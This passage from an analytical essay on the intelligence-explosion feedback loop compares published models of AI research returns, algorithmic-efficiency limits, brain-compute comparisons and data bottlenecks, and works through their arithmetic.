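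The post suggests judging whether ideas are running out by watching the time between major inventions on the scale of the transformer. It describes this as weak evidence, because researchers often recognise such inventions only years later, and because the current rate of discovery is a poor guide to ideas that nobody has tried to find.

A commenter on the post objected that all these tests might measure the wrong thing. AI could multiply a mental ability that people have never been able to increase, such as learning from very few examples, or do a thousand years' worth of human theoretical work in a few years. Past returns to human labour would then be weak evidence about returns to AI labour. The post's writer replied that early AI researchers will probably work much like a large human workforce, especially under human managers, so weak returns at that stage would still make a loop less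 likely to start. This reply is fair for the first few doublings. The objection is harder to dismiss for later ones, but it is also hard to test, because the absence of an explosion at one level of capability does not rule one out at the next.

Many of these tests also depend on figures that only the developers have, and according to the post, existing transparency laws largely don't require developers to publish such evidence.

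## Calibrated models: is the loop strong enough now?

Developers publish few of the figures that would show how strong the loop is, so modelers estimate its links separately and combine the estimates. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loop was probably still too weak to accelerate by itself. Later that month, Naam wrote that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger. In October, Tadepalli reported in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that an explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations.

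These results conflict less than they seem to. Naam credits his chart of the loop's strength to Cunningham and colleagues' model. Tadepalli asks whether the loop would eventually accelerate, not whether it is strong enough today.

Cunningham and colleagues test for "self-sustaining acceleration" and avoid the term "recursive self-improvement". Some people use that term for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for super-exponential or fully autonomous growth (METR, 2026).

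### What one more point of capability has to add

Their condition for acceleration multiplies three factors:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of efficiency > 1

The first factor is r. The other two multiply to give the theory section's m, the percentage rise in research effort for each 1% rise in efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both grow 3-fold a year, so they set the first factor at 1. They measure capability in ECI points and set the third factor at 6.5, so each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the product of the three factors to exceed 1, the second must exceed 1/6.5, which means each extra point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about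 15% more productive.

The second factor is the hardest to measure. Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, and assume that AI was adding nothing to productivity at that point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If AI made research 4 times as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff estimated in the spring survey, each point added about 9%. At that rate, effort doubled every 8 points, but it needed to double every 4.5.

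The paper stops at comparing 9% with 15%, but simple arithmetic turns the comparison into a single number for the loop's strength:

1 × (ln 4 / 16) × 6.5 = 0.56

So the loop is at about 56% of the threshold. If AI only doubled research productivity, it would be at 28%. If efficiency grew 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold while effort still grew 3-fold, the first factor would rise to 2.1 and the loop would reach about 120% of the threshold, which is enough for acceleration. This table applies the same arithmetic to other inputs.

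| Rise in research effort over 16 points | Efficiency grows 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 1.6-fold | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.18 |

Two of these cases show how much the uncertainty matters. Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes three months. In the 0.56 case, each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before, and a thousandfold gain takes six and a half years. In the 1.18 case, each doubling takes 3.5% less time than the one before, and the same gain takes a little over two years. Published estimates of just one input, the rate of algorithmic progress, differ enough to produce either result.

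A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot as long as some outside input keeps growing. In a loop at 0.56, each 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further 0.56%, then another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. If staff and experimental compute kept growing steadily, this loop would eventually make algorithmic progress about 2.3 times as fast as without it. Growth in training compute would speed up progress further. If all these inputs stopped growing, progress would slow down.

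For the same reason, rapid progress at one company doesn't show that the loop has crossed the threshold. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that Anthropic, in a filing for its planned stock-market listing, said it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. That definition concerns the speed of progress, so a company could meet it with a loop that still depends on new chips and staff. Some sceptics quoted in the article suspect that much of Anthropic's progress comes from growing spending on compute.

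### How reliable is the 0.56?

Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. It also comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points run up to Opus 4.8. A larger problem is that the survey measured the productivity of staff, who account for only about a third of research effort by Ho and Whitfill's estimate. A fourfold gain for staff therefore raises total effort only 1.6-fold, which lowers the loop's estimated strength from 0.56 to 0.19.

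The first factor may also be too high. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute that runs coding models suggests that effort now grows faster than 3-fold a year. If effort grew 7-fold a year and efficiency still grew 3-fold, the loop's strength would be 0.32. Cunningham and colleagues keep the 3-fold figure for effort partly because their estimate of efficiency growth comes from 2024, before coding agents used much compute.

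A further difficulty is that some methods work better in larger training runs. The 6.5 comes from the relation between capability and training compute, so it applies to algorithms only if doubling efficiency raises capability as much as doubling compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach's team for pretraining gains of 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If developers with fixed compute could manage only the smaller gain while effort still grew 3-fold a year, the loop's strength would be about 0.21.

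The estimate could be too low mainly because it averages over more than a year. Suppose AI doubled research effort over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last 4. The average would be the same, but the loop's strength over the last 4 points would be 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did much more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

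Anthropic's informal polls don't clearly show such a rise. The productivity gain that staff reported doubled in the few months to October. METR estimates progress of 29 points a year on Anthropic's own index, which is nearly 10 points in four months. One doubling in 10 points gives a loop strength of about 0.5, even if the polls are accurate and labour is the only input. This check is weak because the polls are unreliable and Anthropic's index differs from the public one.

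The estimate also omits a second loop. Better algorithms for running models let the same chips support more AI researchers, who can then improve the algorithms for both training and running models. Cunningham and colleagues show that the two loops' strengths add, so together they could cross the threshold even if neither does alone. With the main loop at 0.56, the second would need a strength of 0.44 to reach the threshold.

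They think the loop is weak now because agents' returns on the NanoGPT speedrun nearly level off after a few thousand dollars of spending. METR's results are a little more favorable than this suggests, but one small training task can't show how useful extra AI researchers would be across a whole company.

Revenue could add another loop, in which better models earn more money, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues derive the condition for acceleration with this loop included, but don't estimate it, because that would require five more elasticities. This acceleration would rely on new hardware, so it could occur even if progress from software alone slows down.

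### Naam's factor of five to ten

Cunningham and colleagues' own inputs give the loop a strength of 0.56, so it would need to be only 1.8 times stronger (1/0.56) to sustain itself. Naam's figure of five to ten times implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which in the same model means that AI raised total research effort only about 1.3- to 1.6-fold over the 16 points.

One way to get his range is to assume that AI made staff two to four times as productive and that labour has a weight of one-third. The loop's strength is then 0.09 to 0.19, so it would have to be 5 to 11 times stronger.

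Cunningham and colleagues describe a second method that can give much the same range. It multiplies the share of research spending used to run AI researchers by the value of a more capable model relative to more copies. Older estimates imply that one ECI point is worth about 15% to 30% more copies. At that rate, the 4.5 points from a doubling of efficiency are worth as much as having two to four times as many AI researchers. If a tenth of research spending went on running them, the loop's strength would again be 0.1 to 0.2. But nobody outside the companies knows the real share, and the estimates of a point's value combine studies of different tasks and different generations of models.

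Naam's range is therefore plausible for the loop in 2026, but it depends on assuming slow algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows 10-fold a year, the loop would need to be only about 2.5 to 5 times stronger. His broader conclusion that the loop was below the threshold is more robust. With a one-third weight on labour and efficiency growing 10-fold a year, staff would have had to become 34 times as productive over the 16 points to reach the threshold.

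The factor is much less informative about fully automated research, which Naam also doubts would cause a runaway explosion. AI would then supply all the research labour and presumably take a far larger share of spending. The second method gives a loop strength of 0.3 to 0.65 if that share is one-third, and 1 to 2 if labour is the only input that matters. AI taking over the work could therefore remove most of a fivefold shortfall, even if new ideas stayed just as hard to find. Whether the rest disappeared would depend on experiments and the true return to research.

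Naam's other arguments include diminishing returns and the need for exponentially more resources. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also estimated a model of the loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. All the models discussed here already assume this, so it alone doesn't show that the loop would fizzle.

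### Why AI must be able to do more, and do it cheaply

Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, rejects the assumption that enough weak researchers can match a strong one. In his model, research consists of many tasks that complement one another. Capability, α, is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and only people can do the rest. Efficiency is how much work AI does on its tasks per unit of inference compute.

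Let L be human labour and X be AI labour, which equals the fixed stock of inference compute multiplied by efficiency. Here σ measures how easily work on one research task can replace work on another. If σ is 0.5, his formula for research output, R, becomes

1/R = α²/X + (1 − α)²/L

This holds while there is enough AI labour for people to leave all the tasks that AI can do. When AI labour is too scarce for that, people return to those tasks and R is L + X. The table gives research output when L is 1, so in the first row a company has ten times as much AI labour as human labour.

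| AI labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 11 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 93 | 926 |
| 100,000 | 4.0 | 100 | 9,107 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, even 100,000 units of AI labour raise output fourfold, because output is limited by how fast people do the other half. With only 10 units of AI labour, extending AI from 90% to 99% of tasks adds nothing, because the same labour is spread over more tasks.

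In general, output can never exceed either of two ceilings:

R ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

R ≤ L + X

The first ceiling is the most that people and unlimited AI labour could produce together, and the second is the total amount of labour. A larger share of automatable tasks raises only the first ceiling, and better efficiency raises only the second.

To see whether the loop accelerates, let A stand for the general level of AI technology. Suppose that AI labour grows in proportion to A^η (eta), while the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ) (mu). The first ceiling then rises as A^(μ/(1−σ)). The second eventually rises as A^η, and research output ends up growing only as fast as the slower of the two. In Jones's equation, the growth rate of A is proportional to R^λ × A^(−β), so research output has to outpace the rising difficulty of new ideas. This gives two conditions,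 and the loop needs both:

efficiency returns: λ × η / β > 1

capability returns: λ × μ / ((1 − σ) × β) > 1

If efficiency grows quickly but the share of human-only tasks shrinks too slowly, people become the bottleneck. If AI learns new tasks quickly but efficiency grows too slowly, a nearly constant amount of AI labour has to do more and more of the research. Fast progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other, because each separately limits research output.

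### From growth rates to 49%

Tadepalli estimates each kind of return by dividing the corresponding growth rate by the growth rate of research effort, which he measures by the number of staff at leading AI companies. Staff numbers grew about 2.4-fold a year, a logarithmic growth rate of 0.86. He estimates that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, a logarithmic rate of 0.92, which gives efficiency returns of 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. If the logarithmic rate of efficiency growth were about 6% lower, these returns would fall to the threshold of 1.

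The capability side takes more steps to estimate, since nobody has published a list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task up to the length of METR's time horizon and none that are longer. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. With σ at 0.61, this gives capability returns of 3.45.

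He then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from its plausible range.

| | Main estimate | 95% range | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Low efficiency returns alone prevented an explosion in 37% of simulations, low capability returns alone in 7%, and both together in another 7%. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% of simulations that produced an explosion as its probability, because that figure depends on the ranges he chose and the data are too noisy for a precise probability. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, since efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations.

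Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The main estimate of that rate shows the problem. Half its weight comes from the study of falling AI prices, which implies a 3.2-fold gain a year. Tadepalli splits the other half equally among estimates for pretraining, for computer vision, and, from Gundlach and colleagues, for methods that work equally well at every scale. The last of these implies a gain of only about 9% a year. Dropping it and rescaling the other weights raises efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.26. There is a case for dropping it because it measures training models rather than running them, but the price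 study covers only openly available models over about a year and a half.

The high capability returns also rest on thin evidence, because the estimate of how quickly automation uses up the remaining work comes from just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If Tadepalli includes tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon automates about 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%, and capability returns fall to about 1.4. If research tasks also can't replace one another at all (a σ of zero), capability returns fall to about 0.5.

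A research task's length may also be a poor guide to whether AI can do it. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had days to work and failed mainly because of poor judgement. If the last tasks that only humans can do are those that need judgement, a longer time horizon on well-defined work might barely reduce their number.

### Adding the missing compute

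The only compute in Tadepalli's model runs AI researchers, so his 49% assumes that a shortage of chips for training and experiments never holds research back. That assumption could matter a lot, because in one version of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, extra researchers add nothing without extra frontier-size experiments.

In a rough calculation, counting experimental compute as part of past effort raises effort growth from 0.86 to 1.15 and lowers efficiency returns to 0.8. If experimental compute then stops growing and labour has a weight of one-third, efficiency returns fall to about 0.27 and capability returns fall to about 0.86, so both are below 1. The same correction lowers r in the historical records, and it may be too large if better algorithms let researchers run more useful experiments on the same chips.

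Tadepalli also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes much better than any person at choosing research directions. His model treats doing an already automated task better only as more efficient labour, which makes a brilliant idea equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. People always keep some of the tasks, so the model doesn't describe fully automated research.

Even without these omissions, the 49% would be consistent with the 0.56. Tadepalli's conditions describe what happens after AI has taken over nearly all research tasks, if recent trends hold until then. Cunningham and colleagues estimate what one more point of capability adds while people still do much of the work. A loop could therefore be well below the threshold in 2026 and still cross it later. Returns to research are also nearly identical in the two analyses, at 1 and 1.07. But the estimates aren't independent, because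 they draw on many of the same studies of algorithmic progress, staff and compute.

### What developers could measure

Cunningham and colleagues want randomised trials that measure how much each extra point of model capability adds. Most existing studies compare working with AI to working without it. A developer could instead give some research teams its current model and others a model 9 points weaker. With returns to research of 1, the loop would be strong enough if the better model made total research effort 4 times as large as with the weaker one. At the average gain of 9% a point, it would make effort only about 2.2 times as large. The trial would have to measure research results as well as coding speed, and developers would need to repeat it as models improved.

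To convert staff productivity into total research effort, we need data on spending. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to report how much of their research budget goes on people, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and how fast each is growing. They also ask for separate figures for researchers and engineers, and for total research spending adjusted for prices, since compute gets cheaper while wages don't. The budget shares would show whether one-third is still a reasonable weight for labour, as long as companies divide their budgets sensibly.

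For algorithmic progress, they want to know how much compute developers have used to train models since 2024, along with efficiency measurements at several scales, which would show how much of the gain remains when training runs stop growing. Tadepalli most wants to know how much compute it takes to run leading models at a fixed level of performance, and how quickly that amount falls when research effort rises. Developers could measure this directly instead of inferring it from the prices of other companies' models.

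Anthropic already has much of the data Tadepalli needs to replace the time horizon. It weighted its 378 kinds of research task by staff time but has published only the totals. Publishing updated ratings for each kind of task every few months would show how fast the human-only share is shrinking and which tasks remain in it.

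## Known limits: how much better algorithms could get

Estimates of the loop's strength apply to AI near its 2026 level. Even an accelerating loop will slow down as its algorithms approach the best possible ones, so how far it goes depends on how much they can still improve. For a few problems in computer science, mathematicians have proved the minimum amount of work any algorithm must do. Nobody has such a proof for AI. The main evidence is a comparison with the human brain, followed by guesses about how far AI could improve on it.

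### What mathematicians can prove

Suppose a program sorts a list by comparing two items at a time. A list of n items can start in n! different orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. In the worst case, the program therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons, which is roughly n × log₂(n). For a million items, the minimum is about 18.5 million. The simplest methods compare nearly every pair, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. Merge sort, which repeatedly merges short sorted lists into longer ones, never needs more than 19 million. That is a 26,000-fold improvement, and no other comparison-based method can lower the worst case by more than about another 3%.

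*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum post by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, uses sorting as a model for AI. The biggest gains came early, between bubble sort in 1956 and quicksort in 1959, and later methods such as Timsort in 2002 were only slightly better. But a proven limit on one approach can leave room for a different one. The proven limit on sorting speed covers only methods that compare items. Counting sort instead counts how often each value occurs, and it takes about 4n steps to sort n whole numbers from a limited range, or 4 million steps for a million numbers.

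For other problems, the best known method is still far from the proven limit. Most of the arithmetic in training a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about n³ steps with the textbook method. Every method needs at least n² steps, because the answer has n² entries. The best known methods take about n^2.37, and nobody knows how much further the exponent can fall. When n is 10,000, these formulas give a trillion steps for the textbook method, 3 billion for the best known methods and 100 million for the proven minimum.

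The formulas leave out constant factors, which can cancel the whole advantage. Sherry and Thompson write in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) that, as far as they know, no one has ever run a famous fast method from 1990 or its successors on a real computer, because the methods' constants are so large.

Nobody has found a comparable floor for learning. A proof needs an exact statement of the problem and of what counts as a correct answer, which sorting has and "become a good AI researcher" lacks. There must be some floor, since no method will train a billion-parameter network with a single subtraction, as the forum post puts it, but it could lie anywhere in an enormous range.

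### How 113 families of algorithms improved

The historical estimates of r drew on Sherry and Thompson's survey of algorithms. They searched 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and sorted the algorithms into 113 families, each solving one exactly defined problem. Nearly half of the families barely improved, but 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, mostly because someone replaced a method whose number of steps grew exponentially with the size of the problem.

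Large problems benefited more, as this table shows.

| Size of the problem | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million items | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion items | 28% | 43% |

Sherry and Thompson take this as a sign that algorithms matter most in fields with large datasets, such as machine learning. The pattern also resembles the finding that transformers' advantage over older networks increases with the size of the training run.

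A big improvement to an algorithm can leave little room for more. According to the Computing Community Consortium (2024), the number of steps needed to find the stretch of a list of n numbers with the largest sum fell from n³ to n. For a million numbers, that is a trillion-fold gain, while 30 years of better hardware brought about 30,000-fold. Any method has to read all n numbers, so only the constant factor can still improve. In another family of algorithms, which arranges data for fast searching, two discoveries in 1971 cut the number of steps from exponential to roughly n × log(n), and by 2021 nobody had found a faster exact method.

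An algorithm family can stop improving before it reaches its limit. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the families known by then, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that it fell because some algorithms were already optimal, but also because the easy ideas had run out or researchers had moved on to approximate methods. AI training is clearly among the problems whose algorithms have improved a lot, but the survey doesn't show whether it is near the start or end of its gains.

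Some of the code that AI developers use is close to a known ceiling, like the kernel in the earlier example, which could at most double in speed. Estimates for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, suggest that a whole training run may also have been close to its ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and its *Grok 4 training resources* gives a total of 246 million hours on H100 chips. Each chip would then have done about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a little over half of its maximum of roughly 10¹⁵ for 16-bit numbers, so even perfect code could not have doubled the speed. Epoch AI warns that its figures rest largely on vague public statements by xAI. The ceiling also depends on the number format, since an H100 can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers.

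### The human learner

Developers can get around a limit on operations per second by finding a method that needs fewer operations, and people seem to learn with such a method. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith (2020) concluded in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* that 10¹⁵ operations per second are more likely than not enough to match the human brain, given the right software. At that rate, a person who becomes an expert in thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds, uses about 10²⁴ operations. Grok 4, which has the largest training run in Epoch AI's published estimates, used about 500 times as many. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* gives an unofficial estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2026 frontier model, which would be about 1,300 times as many as a person uses.

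A 500-fold gap is nine doublings of algorithmic efficiency, but the brain estimate could be wrong by far more. Carlsmith mainly counts signals between nerve cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between cells), and each carries a signal once every one to ten seconds, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Scaling up from neural networks that imitate the retina gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰, which Carlsmith treats as weak evidence that the main range is too low. He puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ operations a second at under 10%.

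| Operations per second to match a brain | Operations in 30 years | Grok 4's training compared with a person's |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 times as much |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 1/2,000 as much |

People would be less efficient learners than Grok 4 only if the last row were right, which Carlsmith considers unlikely. The comparison is also loose because Grok 4 and a human expert have different abilities. The model can answer some questions about nearly every subject, while the expert can complete long projects that the model can't.

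People also learn from far fewer words than models do. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day, a generous assumption, takes in about 330 million words in 30 years. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, gives a loose figure of hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) for frontier models. Even 100 trillion tokens, or about 75 trillion words, would be more than 200,000 times what the person takes in. This gap is far larger than the gap in compute because a brain does much more computing per word. The word count also leaves out what people learn from sight, touch and their own actions.

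Evolution may have done much of the brain's learning in advance. When commenters on *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* cited the brain as proof that better algorithms exist, its writer compared evolution to the long training a model gets before developers adjust it for a new task. He pointed out that many animals can do a great deal on the first day of their lives. On this view, the 10²⁴ operations cover only the final adjustment.

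But evolution can't have passed on much detailed knowledge. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden note that the instructions for the brain have to fit into the genome, which holds at most about 10⁹ bits. The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, so the genome has no more than one bit for every 100,000 synapses. People therefore mostly inherit a good way of learning and a rough layout. Evolution needed an immense amount of trial and error to find these, which suggests that AI researchers may find the search hard too. That would raise the difficulty parameter, β, without lowering the ceiling.

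A more serious problem for the comparison is that evolution developed the brain's way of learning and its hardware together. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have to find methods that suit those chips, and even the best of those methods may not match the brain.

The brain doesn't set an upper bound on algorithmic efficiency either. Carlsmith compares his estimate to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to cross the river, though a better design might need far fewer. Commenters on the forum post added that biology constrains the brain, since nerve cells fire at most about a hundred times a second and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal.

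### Guessing the distance to the ceiling

Davidson and Houlden try to estimate how much better algorithms could get. They start from the first AI that can do all of AI research and assume that training it takes 10²⁸ FLOP, four orders of magnitude more than the 10²⁴ FLOP a person uses to learn. Both figures are uncertain, so they put the gap at two to six orders of magnitude. They then list reasons why learning could be more efficient than it is in people, and guess a factor of improvement for each.

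| Source of further gains | Guess |
|---|---|
| Enough experience to use the brain's full capacity | 10- to 100,000-fold |
| More of the learning time spent on relevant material | 3- to 10-fold |
| Better teaching material | 3- to 300-fold |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3- to 100-fold |
| Combining the best of the differences between people | 3- to 10-fold |
| Better learning rules than evolution found | 3- to 30-fold |
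| Direct exchange of information between copies | 3- to 10-fold |

The low guesses multiply to about 4 orders of magnitude and the high ones to about 14. The pair cut the 14 to 10 because it seemed extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the first step puts the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated AI researcher.

The first row of the table contributes most of the uncertainty. It relies on a rule of thumb that developers should train transformers on about 20 tokens per parameter. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses counts as a parameter and each second of life as one token, a person gets 10⁹ tokens but would need 2 × 10¹⁵ under the rule. By this reasoning, a better balance between parameters and data could save 4.5 orders of magnitude of compute. But a second of sight and sound could just as well count as a thousand tokens, which would shrink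 the shortage from two-million-fold to two-thousand-fold. Forethought concedes that the brain may follow a completely different rule.

The physical constraints are better established than their effect on efficiency. Signals in the brain travel slowly, each synapse can learn only from what happens near it, and the brain, unlike a transformer, can't reuse one set of connection strengths in many places. Nobody has measured how much these constraints reduce the brain's efficiency, which is why the range is as wide as 3 to 100. The remaining rows are similar guesses.

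If the seven guesses were independent, and each factor were equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the product of the factors would lie between about 6 and 12 orders of magnitude 95% of the time. So the cut from 14 to 10 isn't drastic. But the errors probably aren't independent, because one mistaken idea about how brains learn could affect several rows.

Gains this large have no precedent. The largest that Forethought found was two orders of magnitude in three years, for training a model to GPT-2's level. The longer record, covering the seven years to 2026, shows a gain of about 700-fold, still less than three orders of magnitude. This is a reason to doubt the upper end in particular, but seven years of data are weak evidence about what is ultimately possible.

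The estimate also measures something slightly different from algorithmic efficiency as defined at the start. It describes how much more capable AI could become with the same training compute, whereas algorithmic efficiency describes how far developers could reduce the compute for the same capability. Reducing 10²⁸ FLOP by 16 orders of magnitude would leave 10¹² FLOP, which a single H100 can do in about a thousandth of a second, and nobody expects that to be enough to train an AI researcher.

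Acceleration would end well before the ceiling. Forethought assumes that r falls by the same amount with every doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the ceiling. Under its central assumptions, r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away. Acceleration then ends when r drops below 1, a sixth of the way to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale, when AI training has become about 70 times as efficient. If the ceiling is only 6 orders of magnitude away, acceleration ends after a 10-fold gain, and if it is 16 orders away, after a gain of about 460-fold. The starting value of r matters more than the distance to the ceiling. If r starts at 3.6, the top of Forethought's range, acceleration lasts for nearly three-quarters of the distance.

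The steady decline in returns is itself a guess. Forethought says returns could stay favourable until the last order of magnitude of improvement, or worsen much sooner, perhaps because further gains need experiments too large for the available chips.

### Data as a limit

Several of the gains in that table depend on better data, which developers may not be able to get. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for a large part of what people call algorithmic progress. His main example is Qwen3, which has nearly the same design and training method as Meta's older Llama 2 but gets much better results. He attributes almost all the difference to Qwen3's training data, which included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions, while Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages.

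Millidge says he is relying on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence. He proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute to see where the gains come from. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a small version of this test, which combined training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Compared with 2019, the newest data made training 12 times as efficient at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the newest recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient.

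The result supports Millidge, within limits. The two gains would multiply to 44-fold if they were independent, but the newest recipe and data together gave only about 15-fold (1.57-fold a year over six years), so the gains overlap. The article also suggests that careful filtering matters more for small models, which have little capacity to waste, and that much of the work on designs went into making large training runs possible at all. The runs, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, were too small to show either effect.

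Better data counts as algorithmic progress under the definition used here, so none of this changes the measured rates, but it does affect how long they can last. Most of the datasets in the experiment were selected from the same collection of web pages, and developers can improve a fixed collection only so much. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* estimates that a frontier model in 2028 would need 4.5 times as much data as is available, but that shortage comes from growing training runs. If the supply of chips is fixed, further progress from data depends on whether AI can keep improving it.

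In July 2026, Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* collected arguments that a lack of data could slow progress towards superintelligence. Tom Reed, formerly of GovAI, thinks AI needs real-world experience to learn many of the skills in AI research, such as judging which ideas are promising, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. Even if every employee of the chip-maker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, Reed would expect months of recording, a failed first attempt and more time to learn how to use the data. He thinks delays like these could lengthen the transition by several years.

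Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for AI companies. These are simulated workplaces or tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards. He says a shortage of human expertise severely limits how fast his company can build them. For example, there are few top specialists to hire for environments that teach models to resist malicious instructions. Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to need enormous numbers of examples of experts at work in every field it is supposed to master.

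Davidson replies that people prove it is possible to learn from far less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's self-driving cars needed. If AI researchers found a learning method that efficient, AI could learn new fields from a few human examples. This is a stronger reply to Patel than to Reed, because no learning method can extract knowledge from data that don't exist.

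AI can produce some of the missing data itself. In mathematics and programming, checking an answer is easier than finding it, so a model can generate many problems and solutions and keep only the solutions that pass the check. Where a computer can simulate the task completely, a model may need no human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues, however, that a simulation of the real world contains only what its makers already know, which is why robots trained in simulation often fail outside it.

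AI research falls somewhere between chess and the physical world in how easily a computer can test ideas. A computer has to run a new training method to find out whether it works, but it doesn't have to wait for factories or patients. Improvements to the data may suit automation especially well. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, observed that many past gains in pretraining data look like progress automated researchers could make by testing one dataset after another. For this part of the work, the shortage of data becomes a need for compute to run experiments. Research judgement is harder to acquire through experiments, because each example of a good or bad decision may take a whole project to produce.

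Developers take the data bottleneck seriously and spend heavily on it. Transformer reports that AI companies' purchases of outside data have risen to billions of dollars a year, and cites guesses that about 20% of their compute goes into generating data. Davidson expects money to overcome the bottleneck. But Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that if developers have to pay experts to cover one skill after another, their models still lack the core ability to learn, and that covering every skill by hand would be slow and very expensive.

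### Where an explosion might stop

Ord lists several limits that could end an intelligence explosion before it reaches perfect rationality, although people often picture it continuing until then. One limit is training data. An AI could be very intelligent and still lack skills for which no data exist, especially skills that people can't put into words. Progress might stall even earlier because of some weakness in the AI that began the process, or because each new system is larger and more complicated than the last and harder to improve. Different explosions could therefore end at different levels.

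The algorithmic paradigm sets a higher limit than these. The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible use of the same compute. AI researchers who only refined neural networks would stop there, while a new kind of algorithm would let them make further progress on the same chips. The hardware paradigm sets the next limit, since even an ideal silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. Getting past that limit would take new factories.

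Even with ideal algorithms and hardware, resources would still limit AI. The solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and spreading to others would be slow. Intelligence itself also has limits. A perfect reasoner would still have to do experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game it started at an unfair disadvantage, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or the choices of other agents.

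## Simulations and expert forecasts: how long the transition would take

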